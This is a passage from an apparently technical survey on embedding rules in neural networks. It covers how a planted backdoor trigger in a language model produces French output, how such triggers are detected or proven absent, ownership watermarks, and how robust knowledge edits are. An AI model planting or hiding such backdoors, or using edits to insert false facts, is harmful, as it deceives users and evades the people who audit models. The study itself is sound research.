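1. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads combine the trigger's tokens into a signal at the last position of the prompt. No single head contributes more than about 3% of the effect.
2. The signal stays at that position through the middle layers. Simple classifiers trained to recognise French from internal values label the text as English for much of this stretch.
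3. A component in the last layer turns the signal into high scores for French words. It accounts for about 62% of the effect.

The first stage could explain the firing rates for different word orders. If the heads assemble each word separately and then add the results, word order should matter little. The full reversal fits this explanation less well, and Kulumba and colleagues can only guess that it conflicts with the positions that later heads rely on.

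The second stage matters for anyone trying to detect a trigger from signs of its output, because the classifiers miss the signal. Yet replacing the values at that one position stops the switch to French at every layer tested. Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as lying at right angles to the model's representation of French. That description is less certain, because they found no stable "French direction" in the middle layers.

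Part of a network can detect a trigger without controlling the response. Antoun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal values down into many separate features. In the 8-billion-parameter model, one feature of an attention layer separated triggered from ordinary prompts perfectly. Yet removing the features selected there didn't reduce the rate of French output, and artificially activating one of them produced French on only 1% of prompts. By contrast, removing a selected group of features from the running total that passes from layer to layer cut the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and activating one of them produced French on 89% of prompts without a trigger.

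Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found a similar gap in language models with a few hundred million parameters. Khilar compared each suspect model's weights with those of clean models, without running the suspect model, and the top candidate was a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases. But when Khilar restored all the weights used in the comparison to their original values, the trigger still fired 97% of the time.

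Internal evidence can therefore suggest which near misses to test, and in some cases point to a trigger nobody knew about, but it doesn't replace measuring the firing rate. Kulumba and colleagues identified their three stages from about 100 prompts, so the signal could still fail to form on a prompt they didn't test. A model may also recognise a trigger but be unable to respond to it. Less than 1% of Gaperon's training text is German, and the experiments on the German trigger gave much less consistent results.

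### Triggers as ownership marks

A company that releases a model may want to prove later that a rival's product is a copy. It can embed a secret rule in its own model, then query the suspect model to check whether the rule fires. The rule must fire only in the owner's model and copies of it, so the test has to distinguish between models as well as between inputs.

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, gave an early formal definition of a marked model. It may misclassify at most a share ε of ordinary inputs and miss the required label on at most a share ε of a secret trigger set. Their experiments used a trigger set of 100 abstract images, each with a randomly chosen label. The classifiers sorted small photographs into 10 classes (CIFAR-10) or 100 (CIFAR-100). The table gives results for models that learned the mark from the start of training.

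| Dataset | Model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Trigger images with the secret label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | unmarked | 93.42% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10 | marked | 93.81% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | unmarked | 74.01% | 1% |
| CIFAR-100 | marked | 73.67% | 100% |

The premise here consists of just 100 images, so 100 runs of the model cover all of it, and the perfect score is also a proof.

An ownership test doesn't need a perfect score, however. Because the labels are random, any unrelated model with ten classes has a 10% chance of matching each one. The chance that it matches 30 or more out of 100 is below one in a million, so the owner could lose most of the mark and still have a strong case. This holds only if the owner fixed the images and labels before seeing the suspect model, which Adi and colleagues ensure with a cryptographic commitment.

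Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *iSeal* that their mark for language models succeeded in 100% of tests on 12 models, including after more than ten kinds of attack. The owner's secret key has 32 hexadecimal digits, so the chance that another owner draws the same key is 16⁻³², or about 3 in 10³⁹. That chance differs from the test's false-alarm rate, which also depends on the similarity threshold and on what unrelated models output, because the test accepts any model whose answer is similar enough to the expected text. Measuring the false-alarm rate requires running the test on unrelated models.

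Marks can also fade when someone modifies the model. Zhao, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *SIF*, tested an older type of planted mark in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mark scored 0.67 after they stored the weights with 8 bits each and 0.32 with 4 bits. After further training on four other tasks, scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.24. None of these changes was aimed at the mark. A firing rate measured on the original model is little evidence of the rate in a compressed or retrained copy, even if the copy performs its ordinary task well.

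### Proving that no trigger exists

In the experiments so far, the tester knew the trigger. Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, developed a method for showing that a network has no trigger that works above a given success rate. They tested it on small networks that recognize handwritten digits.

The experiments had to limit the term "trigger" to a rectangular patch of known size, here 3 × 3 pixels, that replaces part of the image and has the same pixel values and position in every image. A trigger's success rate is the share of test images that get the target label once the patch is added. The method would need changes to cover a pattern that blends into the image, and it can't generally handle patterns that vary from image to image.

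These limits also make a proof feasible. The verifier starts from a real image and leaves only the nine patch pixels free, while the earlier four-pixel patch rule left 780 free, so its bounds can stay much tighter. For each of the 676 possible positions, it bounds the network's scores over all possible patches. If the bounds show that the target label can't get the highest score on at least one image in a group, no patch at that position works on the whole group. Otherwise, a solver looks for a single patch that could work on every image.

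In the first experiment, Pham and Sun tested 51 networks on the first 100 test images, with each digit in turn as the target label. In 455 of 510 cases (89%), the verifier proved that no trigger worked on all 100 images. This doesn't rule out a patch that works on 95% of images, because such a patch would probably fail on at least one of the 100.

To rule out such patches, they combined the verifier with sampling. If a trigger has a success rate of at least θ, it works on all of K randomly chosen images with a probability of at least θᴷ. The verifier can then clear such a group at most a share 1 − θᴷ of the time. For θ = 0.9 and K = 5, this limit is

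1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

If the verifier clears random groups significantly more often than that, a trigger with a 90% success rate is unlikely to exist. This statistical conclusion rests on many proofs, and the user chooses its error rates.

Pham and Sun's example network has three hidden layers of ten neurons each. With error rates of 1%, they needed 95 groups of five images to rule out a trigger for the label 0. Fewer groups could not have been enough under their settings, so the verifier must have cleared all 95. Their stopping rule was very cautious, because if a trigger with a 90% success rate existed, the probability of the verifier clearing even six groups in a row would be less than 0.5%.

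Because of this caution, many of the larger experiments ran out of time. Pham and Sun tested six networks with limits of two or ten hours per target label. In the best setting, with θ = 0.9 and K = 5, they ruled out triggers for all ten labels in three networks and for nine labels in a fourth. Lowering θ to 0.8 makes the claim stronger but requires more groups, and more runs timed out.

At θ = 0.8 the method also found two working triggers in a network that Pham and Sun had trained only on clean data. A patch that reliably produces one label therefore doesn't prove tampering, and an owner who uses such a patch to identify their model should check that it doesn't work in unrelated models.

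Finally, they trained 45 networks with a planted white square and searched for the trigger. The search recovered the exact square in 33 of them. In the other 12, more than a quarter of the total, training had not embedded a working version of this simple rule, so there was nothing to recover. Either the square succeeded on fewer than 80% of images or the network gave every image the target label. The search was easier than a real audit, since Pham and Sun kept only images on which the planted square worked.

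## Facts in language models under rewording and negation

An edited fact is harder to test than a planted trigger because whether it should activate depends on the prompt's meaning. Suppose someone edits a language model to give English as the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. The model should then answer "English" whenever a prompt asks for her mother tongue, however the prompt is worded. Researchers can test only a few of the possible wordings, and the results depend heavily on which ones they choose.

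### How an edit ties a subject to a new object

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, describe the procedure that most current weight-editing methods share. For the Darrieux example, it has four steps:

1. Find the token and the layer where a change to the model's internal values most affects the answer. The token is usually the last one in the subject's name, here "Darrieux".
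2. Record the vector k that enters a weight matrix W at that token and layer. This vector is the key.
3. Use gradient descent to find an output vector m that would make the model answer "English".
4. Change W by a matrix Δ so that it turns k into m.

To edit many facts at once, the method solves a least-squares problem:

minimise Σᵢ ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − mᵢ‖² + λ Σⱼ ‖Δkⱼ‖²

The sum over i covers the facts to edit. The sum over j covers a sample of unrelated text, for which the layer's output should stay the same, and λ sets the weight given to this requirement.

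If the new output must match m exactly, the solution for a single fact is

Δ = (m − Wk)aᵀ

where a is a vector scaled so that aᵀk = 1. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, use an update of this form, spread over several layers. For an input with a different key k′, the update moves the layer's output by (aᵀk′)(m − Wk). The edit has its full effect if aᵀk′ is 1, 30% of it if aᵀk′ is 0.3, and none if aᵀk′ is 0. Whether an edit fires on a reworded prompt therefore depends largely on how well the new key lines up with the old one.

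In most language models, the values at a token depend only on that token and the text before it. The prompts "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" therefore have the same key at "Darrieux", so under this formula the edit changes the output there by the same amount, with or without the negation. Any difference between the two answers must arise when the model processes the words after the name.

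### What the usual tests cover

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define the three standard requirements for an edit:

- **Reliability:** the model gives the new answer to the exact prompt used for the edit.
- **Generality:** it also gives the new answer to any rewording, and answers consistently when a question depends on the fact.
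- **Specificity:** its answers about unrelated facts stay the same.

Generality is defined over the whole premise region, but researchers score both generality and specificity on short lists of prompts. This resembles the verifiability criterion, except that it does not require a score of 100%.

The scores are also averages over many facts, with only a few prompts for each. A generality score of 80% could mean that 80% of the edited facts hold under every rewording, or that every fact holds under 80% of its rewordings, so the score doesn't show how reliable any particular fact is. The certificates discussed earlier avoid this ambiguity by sampling many prompts from one stated distribution.

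Specificity tests have another gap, because most unrelated prompts are far from the edge of the premise region. Adding "not" to a prompt about the same subject makes a much harder test. The new object is then the wrong answer, but neither a list of paraphrases nor a list of unrelated questions would include the negated prompt.

### Asking what the answer is not

Liu and colleagues tested these near misses on Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion), using nine editing methods and four datasets. They made 2,000 edits per dataset, in batches of 100. They also reversed the experiment by editing with a negated sentence, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English", then asking the model for her mother language.

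The table shows how often Llama 3 produced the new object, counting only exact matches. Each cell gives the range across the nine methods. High scores are good when both the edit and the question contain "not" or neither does, and bad when only one does.

| Dataset | Edit "is", ask "is" | Edit "is", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 96–98% | 67–77% | 96–98% | 76–86% |
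| ZsRE | 94–96% | 83–89% | 94–96% | 82–92% |
| MQuAKE | 78–97% | 52–65% | 77–96% | 67–82% |
| WikiCounterfact | 65–78% | 4–8% | 59–74% | 34–56% |

On the first three datasets, the edited model usually still answered "English" when the prompt asked what the language is not. Qwen2.5 did so less consistently, at rates of 52% to 75% on Multi-CounterFact, 53% to 89% on ZsRE and 26% to 54% on MQuAKE. Its edits also succeeded less often.

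Liu and colleagues conclude that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets, but their WikiCounterfact results don't fit this. By exact match, adding "not" reduced the new object's share by 57 to 73 percentage points in Llama 3 and left it at 2% to 15% in Qwen2.5. They describe this dataset as usually the worst for wrong answers, but the exact-match scores show the opposite. Under a looser criterion, which requires only that the new object be more probable than the old one, Llama 3's near success becomes a clear failure, because the new object was still more probable on 76% to 81% of the negated prompts.

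### Would an unedited model do better?

Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to shortcuts. They compare editing to an adversarial attack on an image classifier, because both methods search for the easiest way to produce a chosen output. Nothing in the editing objective penalises producing "English" in the wrong context, so in their view the edit links "Darrieux" to "English" largely regardless of the words in between.

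A simpler possible explanation for the "is not" results is that the model handles negation poorly. People often write "X is not Y" to deny something a reader might believe, so an unedited model might well continue "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French". If it did, the edited model would be treating the new fact just as the unedited model treated the old one. Liu and colleagues report no scores for unedited models on these prompts, so this part of the experiment can't distinguish a bad edit from a general weakness with negation.

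The reversed experiment doesn't have this problem. After an edit with "is not English", a plain question about Darrieux's mother tongue should still get the old answer, "French". If the model answers "English" instead, the edit must have caused it. This happened on 76% to 86% of Multi-CounterFact prompts in Llama 3, because the editing procedure searches for an output vector that makes "English" follow the prompt and includes no prompt that "English" should not follow. These methods were designed to install positive facts, so the experiment uses them outside their intended purpose, but it is good evidence that the connecting words have little effect on the edits.

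Another test supports the shortcut explanation without using negation. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) tests whether other facts about the same subject survive an edit. For example, changing the name of the musician Prince's sibling shouldn't change his mother's name. ROME, an early method that edits a single layer, scored only 0.27 out of 1 on this test in GPT2-XL and 0.53 in Llama 2. On unrelated prompts from another dataset, it scored 0.86 and 0.91. The usual specificity test therefore misses much of the damage, which is concentrated on the edited subject.

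Paraphrase tests are unlikely to detect such a shortcut. Most paraphrases keep the subject's name, so a model that links "Darrieux" to "English" regardless of the question would pass them.

### True or false?

In Liu and colleagues' other test, the model must answer "True" or "False" to a complete statement, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English". The prompt already contains the new object, so an edit that only makes the word "English" more likely is not enough.

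Scores were much lower than on the original prompts. Llama 3 answered "True" in 46% to 77% of the counted cases on Multi-CounterFact, 60% to 71% on ZsRE, 46% to 66% on WikiCounterfact and 16% to 34% on MQuAKE. Qwen2.5 scored 27% to 37% on Multi-CounterFact and 46% to 55% on ZsRE. It stayed below 19% on the other two datasets, except that one method reached 74% on MQuAKE.

The method AlphaEdit showed no drop in Llama 3, where it scored 65.4% on the original WikiCounterfact prompts and 65.8% on the true-or-false version. Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe the drop as universal.

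The selection of cases also lowers the scores somewhat. It leaves out statements that the model called true both before and after the edit, but keeps those that changed from true to false. Suppose a model calls 40 of 100 statements true before the edit, and after the edit it calls 90% of those 40 and 90% of the other 60 true. The selection removes 36 successes from the 40 but keeps the 4 failures, so the score is 54 out of 64, or 84%, instead of 90%. This effect is too small to explain scores of 15%.

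A high score would also be hard to interpret, because a damaged model could reach 100% by labeling every statement true. This might explain the 74% outlier, since the same method produced the new object on only 38% of the original prompts. Adding false statements about the same subjects would show whether the model labels those true as well.

### Doubt, related questions and free answers

Cao and colleagues also tested whether edits persist when the user disputes them. One prompt contains the new answer, a claim that it contradicts the user's understanding, and a request to rethink. The other contains the old fact stated as true, an apology worded as if the model had already agreed, and the question again. The table gives success rates for 120 edits, including results for the researchers' own method, MEGA.

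| Model | Method | Original prompt | Paraphrases | General doubt | Old fact asserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | ROME | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| GPT2-XL | MEMIT | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| GPT2-XL | MEGA | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | ROME | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | MEMIT | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | MEGA | 0.99 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

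ROME and MEMIT, which edits several layers, were far less robust to doubt than to rewording. But whether the rule should fire on these prompts is debatable, because a prompt that asserts the old fact and shows the model agreeing with it gives a good reason to repeat it. The fairest comparison would be with an unedited model under the same pressure to give up a fact from its training.

MEGA gets its near-perfect scores without changing the weights. It adjusts the model's internal values while the model answers, but only when a separate detector classifies the prompt as being about the edited fact. This is much like the wrapper described earlier, except that the detector measures similarity instead of testing for the premise exactly.

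An edit should also affect questions whose answers depend on the new fact. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured this while studying how attackers could use editing to insert false or harmful statements. In Llama 3, ROME succeeded on 99% of direct questions and their paraphrases, but only 58% of related questions, up from 22% before the edit. MEMIT succeeded on 72% and 39%, respectively. Specificity was low, at 42% for ROME and 37% for MEMIT.

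Some scoring methods make edits look more successful than they are in ordinary use. One is teacher forcing, in which the test supplies the correct beginning of the answer before checking each later token. If the answer is "Illinois Institute of Technology", the model sees "Illinois Institute of" before it has to produce "Technology", which takes little knowledge of the edited fact. Liu and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues (2025), who found that some editing methods do much worse when the model has to write the whole answer on its own.

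### Do edits survive further training?

An edit that passes every test may still disappear when someone trains the model for another task. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues studied this in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (2026), using 254 combinations of models, editing methods, numbers of edits and training methods. The later training used commonsense or multi-step questions and did not aim to remove the edits.

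The table shows success rates for 1,000 ZsRE edits before and after training on commonsense questions. LoRA trains a small set of added weights, while full fine-tuning can change all the weights.

| Model | Editing method | Before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99% | 85% | 99% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99% | 85% | 99% |
| GPT2-XL | MEMIT | 78% | 44% | 81% |
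| GPT2-XL | AlphaEdit | 93% | 55% | 25% |
| Llama 2 | MEMIT | 51% | 47% | 10% |
| Llama 2 | AlphaEdit | 93% | 50% | 24% |

Full fine-tuning erased most of the edits in Llama 2 but almost none in GPT-J. AlphaEdit's edits were often more fragile than MEMIT's. AlphaEdit places its changes in directions that existing knowledge hardly uses. Cheng and colleagues suggest that later training can overwrite those directions freely because they have little effect on the training loss.

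When fine-tuning erases an edit, the model doesn't always return to its old answer. For example, one edit changed the engraver Laurent Cars's place of work from Paris to Philadelphia, but after fine-tuning the model answered London. A few failed edits also began to work after fine-tuning, possibly because it had removed other edits that interfered with them.

Average success can hide changes like these, so Cheng and colleagues also report the share of successful edits that later fail. Some of these shares are inconsistent with the averages. For 10,000 MEMIT edits from CounterFact in GPT-J, success fell from 99.1% to 94.3% after LoRA, which means fewer than 6% of the edits failed afterwards. Yet the reported share of successful edits that later failed is 22.4%, so the two measures can't be using the same criterion on the same edits.

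Their advice on removing unwanted edits also needs more support. In one experiment with 100 AlphaEdit edits in Llama 2, training only the edited layers reduced success from 96% to 66%, training only the other layers reduced it to 72%, and training all layers left it at 98%. But in the main results for the same model, method, dataset and number of edits, success fell from 100% to between 48% and 66%. Training all layers may therefore remove as many edits as training selected ones.

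### Better results from newer methods

Several methods from 2026 handle rewording and multi-step questions much better, and they are the strongest reply to these criticisms. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes CoT2Edit, which trains a model once to reason from supplied facts. When a question arrives, CoT2Edit searches a store of edited facts, adds the closest match to the prompt, and lets the model reason before it answers. The table compares CoT2Edit with AlphaEdit. Fu and colleagues present the "neighbourhood" score as a measure of multi-step reasoning.

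| Model | Dataset and test | AlphaEdit | CoT2Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | CounterFact, paraphrases | 81.8% | 89.5% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | CounterFact, neighbourhood | 67.9% | 93.6% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | MQuAKE, neighbourhood | 73.6% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3 (14B) | CounterFact, paraphrases | 87.3% | 98.9% |
| Qwen3 (14B) | CounterFact, neighbourhood | 68.5% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3 (14B) | MQuAKE, neighbourhood | 76.7% | 92.2% |

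Without the extra training, Llama 3's paraphrase score on CounterFact fell to 50.5%, even though the system still supplied the facts. For someone who only needs correct answers, CoT2Edit is a better solution than editing the weights. It doesn't show that a fact in the weights activates reliably, because it never puts the edited fact there. If the search returns the wrong fact, the model has no edited knowledge to use instead.

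Multi-step questions remain difficult for MEGA. In one test, an edit changes who Prince's sibling is, and the model must then name the sibling of Paisley Park Records' founder (Prince). MEGA scored 0.45 on such questions in GPT2-XL and 0.25 in Llama 2, still well above ROME's 0.00 and 0.04.

Reliability and specificity also conflict in methods that put the new fact in the prompt. Wang and colleagues found that an earlier method, which rewarded only successful edits, learned to drop the examples that protect neighbouring facts. Their own method rewards all three standard requirements, which are reliability, generality and specificity. In Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), it raised reliability from 87.1% to 91.1%, while generality fell slightly, from 79.1% to 77.7%. Specificity rose from 41.0% to 63.4%, so the model still gave wrong answers for more than a third of the neighbouring facts tested.

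Guo and colleagues offer the best evidence that the weight-editing method itself can be improved. They work with diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words anywhere in a text and can use the words on both sides. In these models, the key at a person's name contains information about the rest of the sentence, so one wording of a fact gives only one of many possible keys. Their editor hides different parts of the sentence, averages the resulting keys, and finds one output vector that works for all of them. It then does the same in the reverse direction, from the object to the subject.

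Guo and colleagues gave the editor more of the premise region to work with, which raised accuracy on reversed questions from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA-8B and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream-7B. Published editors for ordinary left-to-right models gain less than three points on such questions. On natural questions with free answers, 32.5% and 44.6% of the previously wrong answers became at least partly correct, but most stayed wrong.

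### Facts learned in ordinary training

Edited facts are unusual because each one comes from a small, sudden change to a few weights. Facts learned in ordinary training might activate more reliably, since they may have appeared many times in different contexts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested whether wrong answers about such facts come from missing knowledge or from a failure to retrieve it.

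They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models from the Gemini, GPT and Gemma families. Each model gave eight random answers per question, and another model marked them. A question's grade, g, is the number of correct answers divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones, leaving out the few that were partial or impossible to mark. Two definitions separate stored facts from accessible ones:

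- A fact is **encoded** if g is above 0.5 on at least one of two tasks that supply the original text, usually about 100 words, up to the point where the answer appears. One task asks the model to continue the text, and the other replaces the last sentence with a question.
- A fact is **known** if g is above 0.5 on all four of a set of ordinary questions. Two ask for the object and two ask for the subject, each with two phrasings.

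For example, a text might describe where the band Oasis played its first concert. A direct question asks for the club, and a reversed question gives the club and asks for the band. The models had to pass the encoding tasks without reasoning, because reasoning might let them work out an answer they had not stored. Calderon and colleagues tested the ordinary questions with and without reasoning.

The strongest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to directly recall roughly a quarter to a third of all facts. With reasoning, that share fell to 11% or 12%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of unencoded facts fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, but failures to recall encoded facts became more common.

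Rare facts were much harder to recall than to encode. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Of these encoded facts, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. Reasoning added 20.1 percentage points for the rare facts and 11.3 for the popular ones.

Reversed questions were harder too. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reversed ones, and reasoning reduced this gap from 9 points to 2. The difficulty disappeared in multiple-choice questions, which Calderon and colleagues take as evidence that the models store the association in both directions. But a model given "Oasis" as an option could also answer using only the direction it learned from the text, by recalling where Oasis first played and comparing that with the club in the question.

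By contrast, Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of rewording in 104 statistical comparisons between questions that closely followed the source text and more natural phrasings. Ordinary facts seem to hold up better under rewording than edited ones, though two phrasings per direction cover only a small part of a premise region.

### What "encoded" means here

A fact counts as encoded if the model answers at least one of two favourable prompts correctly, and as known if it answers all of four less favourable ones correctly. The gap between encoding and recall therefore depends partly on these different pass requirements. A model with a 90% chance of passing any question, independently of the others, would pass at least one of two questions 99% of the time and all four only 66% of the time. This reproduces most of the reported gap without any difference between storing and retrieving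 facts.

Real questions about one fact are not independent, so this calculation exaggerates the effect. It also can't explain why reasoning helps encoded facts so much more than others. Among facts that the reasoning models did not recall directly, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded ones but at most 20% of the rest. The encoding tasks therefore measure something relevant to later recall. But the size of the gap comes partly from the definitions, and a fairer comparison would use the same number of questions and the same pass rule on both sides.

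The label "known" is also much weaker than the verifiability criterion. A fact can count as known even if the model gets three of eight attempts wrong on each of the four questions, so the rule could fail to fire in 37.5% of tests.

The original text may make the encoding tasks easier by narrowing the possible answers. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts, but a long passage about a person can reveal a decade, a country or a profession. The encoding rates would probably be lower if "encoded" required a correct answer without such clues, and might be higher if it allowed evidence from the model's internal values.

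### Supplying only the first token

A model that answers a question wrongly can often produce the correct answer when given its first token. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, the first token of the correct answer and let them complete it. On English questions whose answers have at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. For all but the three weakest models, the share was 40% to 50% and hardly depended on size.

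Random tokens reduced accuracy in every model, and plausible but wrong tokens reduced it in the Llama 3.1 models where the researchers tried them. But a correct token can help a model guess an answer without having stored the fact. For example, a model asked for the host city of the 1900 Olympics could guess "Paris" if given "P" as the start of the answer. Sok and colleagues therefore say that a corrected answer doesn't by itself show that the model had encoded the fact.

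A control for guessing paired questions that have the same type of answer. Each question was tested twice, once with the first token of its own correct answer and once with the first token of its partner's. The model had assigned the two tokens about equal probability before either was supplied. If the token only narrowed down the options, the model should complete both answers with equal confidence. In four models, the correct token led to the more confident completion on 60% to 67% of questions, compared with 50% by chance.

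This is good evidence that the models store some information about answers they fail to give. But it is evidence about an average, and we can infer little from it about any one fact, since the wrong token led to the more confident completion on at least a third of questions. The models also couldn't use this information well on their own. When Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) tried 36 possible first characters, the candidates included a correct answer for two-thirds of the questions, but the model was usually still more confident in its own wrong choice.

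Sok and colleagues also checked whether the models could reach the corrected answers by reasoning, without a hint. In the 8-billion-parameter model, at least one of 16 reasoning attempts was right for 77% of the errors that the first token had corrected, compared with 59% of all errors. They treat one success in 16 as a sign that the fact is encoded and attribute this criterion to Calderon and colleagues. But Calderon and colleagues exclude reasoning from their encoding tasks and require a majority of correct answers. The one-in-16 criterion is easy to meet, since a model with a 10% chance of guessing right on each attempt would meet it for 81% of questions.

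## How strong the demand for certain firing is

A fact in a language model can count as known even if the model often gets it wrong, while an image classifier fails the verifiability criterion if it makes one mistake in 10,000. Which standard is reasonable depends on what each one implies and what a model loses by meeting it.

### Which demand implies which

A rule that fires throughout its premise region also gets a perfect score on converted inputs and meets any required firing rate. No other implication holds among the four demands, as five models for the patch rule show.

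| Model | Fires on every converted test image | Fires on the whole premise region | Fires on 99% of new patched digits | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original model, unchanged | no | no | no | yes |
| Answers 8 to everything | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Answers 8 on a memorised list of the converted test images, otherwise unchanged | yes | no | no | yes |
| Answers 8 on every patched image except one in the test set, otherwise unchanged | no | no | yes | yes |
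| The wrapper described earlier | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The model with the memorised list passes the verifiability test without having learned anything general, while the model with a single exception fails even though it follows the rule far better.

If a model must fire throughout the region and be strictly selective, those two demands determine its label for every possible input. Any model that meets both therefore gives the same labels as the wrapper, regardless of how its weights produce them.

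The verifiability criterion gets stricter as the test list gets longer. Suppose a model fails on one converted input in 10,000, and the test inputs are independent. It would pass on all 38 Iris inputs 99.6% of the time, on all 10,000 MNIST inputs 37% of the time, and on all 271,617 RNA inputs almost never.

For a network, a firing rate of exactly 1 is nearly the same as certain firing. The scores vary continuously, so if another digit scores strictly higher than 8 at one point in the premise region, it also does so at every point in the region within some small distance. If the test distribution gives each such neighbourhood nonzero probability, the firing rate must be below 1. But the gap below 1 can be far too small for sampling to detect. If the failures fill a cube that is 0.01 wide in each of the 780 free pixels, a uniformly random patched image lands in it with probability 10⁻¹⁵⁶⁰.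 A search that follows the network's gradients might still find it.

### Conflicts with accuracy and with other rules

Let p be the share of ordinary inputs that satisfy the premise, and let q be the share of those inputs whose true label differs from the rule's. A model that always obeys the rule gets all of these differing inputs wrong, so

error on ordinary inputs ≥ pq

If 2% of ordinary inputs satisfy the premise and 60% of those have a true label other than the one the embedded knowledge gives, the model's error rate is at least 1.2%, however accurate it is on other inputs.

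Spreading the rule over an ensemble, as Huang and colleagues do, can help with inputs that satisfy only part of the premise. It can't reduce the error below pq, because inputs that satisfy the whole premise must get the rule's label.

Preservation compares this error with the original model's. If the original model was right on a share a of the ordinary inputs in the premise region, and the other labels stay the same, then

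acc(M, D) − acc(M′, D) = p(a − (1 − q))

With a = 95% and the numbers above, accuracy falls by 1.1 percentage points, which exceeds a tolerance of 1 point. But if the rule is right on 98% of these inputs and the original model on 90%, embedding the rule raises accuracy by 0.16 points. The size of the conflict therefore depends on how often the rule is wrong on ordinary data. The conflict almost disappears if ordinary inputs never contain the trigger, because p is then close to zero.

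Allowing some failures doesn't reduce the error by much. Suppose the rule has to fire on only a share η of the ordinary inputs in its premise region. Even if it fails to fire only where the rule is wrong, the error is at least p(q − (1 − η)). For η = 90%, this is 1.0%, compared with 1.2% when the rule has to fire on all of them. The error can reach zero only if the rule fires on at most 40% of these inputs.

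Rules with different labels also conflict wherever their premises overlap, as the tree experiments with several rules illustrated. For rules made of feature ranges, a program can check for overlap before any embedding by looking for a feature that appears in both rules with ranges that don't meet. If there is no such feature, the premises overlap, and someone has to decide which rule takes precedence and exclude the overlap from the other rule's premise.

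### Conflicts with robustness

Suppose an ordinary input x has the true label 3 and lies within distance r of the premise region. The rule requires the label 8 at the converted input c(x). Robustness at radius r requires the label 3 at every input within r of x, including c(x), so no model can satisfy both requirements.

This doesn't matter for the patch rule at the usual small L∞ radii, because patched digits lie far outside them. In L0, however, every image is at most four pixels away from the premise region, so a network that always obeys the patch rule can't be robust to four-pixel changes on any digit except 8.

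Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's error under small changes into two parts. Natural error comes from inputs that it already gets wrong, and boundary error comes from inputs that it gets right but that a small change can push across a decision boundary. An embedded rule can add to both. If b is the share of ordinary inputs that lie outside the premise region, within r of it, and have another true label, then

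error under changes up to r ≥ pq + b

With b = 3% and the earlier values of p and q, at least 4.2% of ordinary inputs can't be both correct and robust.

This conflict comes from the rule, so it doesn't show that robustness and accuracy conflict in general. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the L∞ distance between images with different labels in four datasets. The closest such pair is 0.737 apart in the MNIST training set and 0.212 apart in CIFAR-10. The smallest distance in each dataset is about 3 to 36 times the change that robustness experiments usually allow, once a few duplicates and very noisy images are left out.

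They also prove that if classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust at radius r. The construction gives each class the score

fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to class i) / r

and chooses the class with the lowest score. For an image in class y, the score of y is 0 and every other score is at least 2. A change of size r moves each score by at most 1, so no other class can overtake y.

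The theorem shows that such a classifier exists, but current training methods don't find it. Yang and colleagues found large gaps between training and test performance in the three most robust methods they tried, and *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise. Applying the theorem to a model with an embedded rule would require counting the premise region as part of the rule's class and measuring the distances again, because measurements on ordinary images alone don't cover that region.

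### Sharp edges need steep slopes

Strict selectivity requires the label to change at the edge of the premise region. Consider two images that differ by one brightness step, 1/255, in one patch pixel. One of them just satisfies the premise and the other just misses it. Suppose the lead of 8 over the image's ordinary label has to rise from −0.5 to +0.5 between them. The slope is then at least

(0.5 − (−0.5)) / (1/255) = 255

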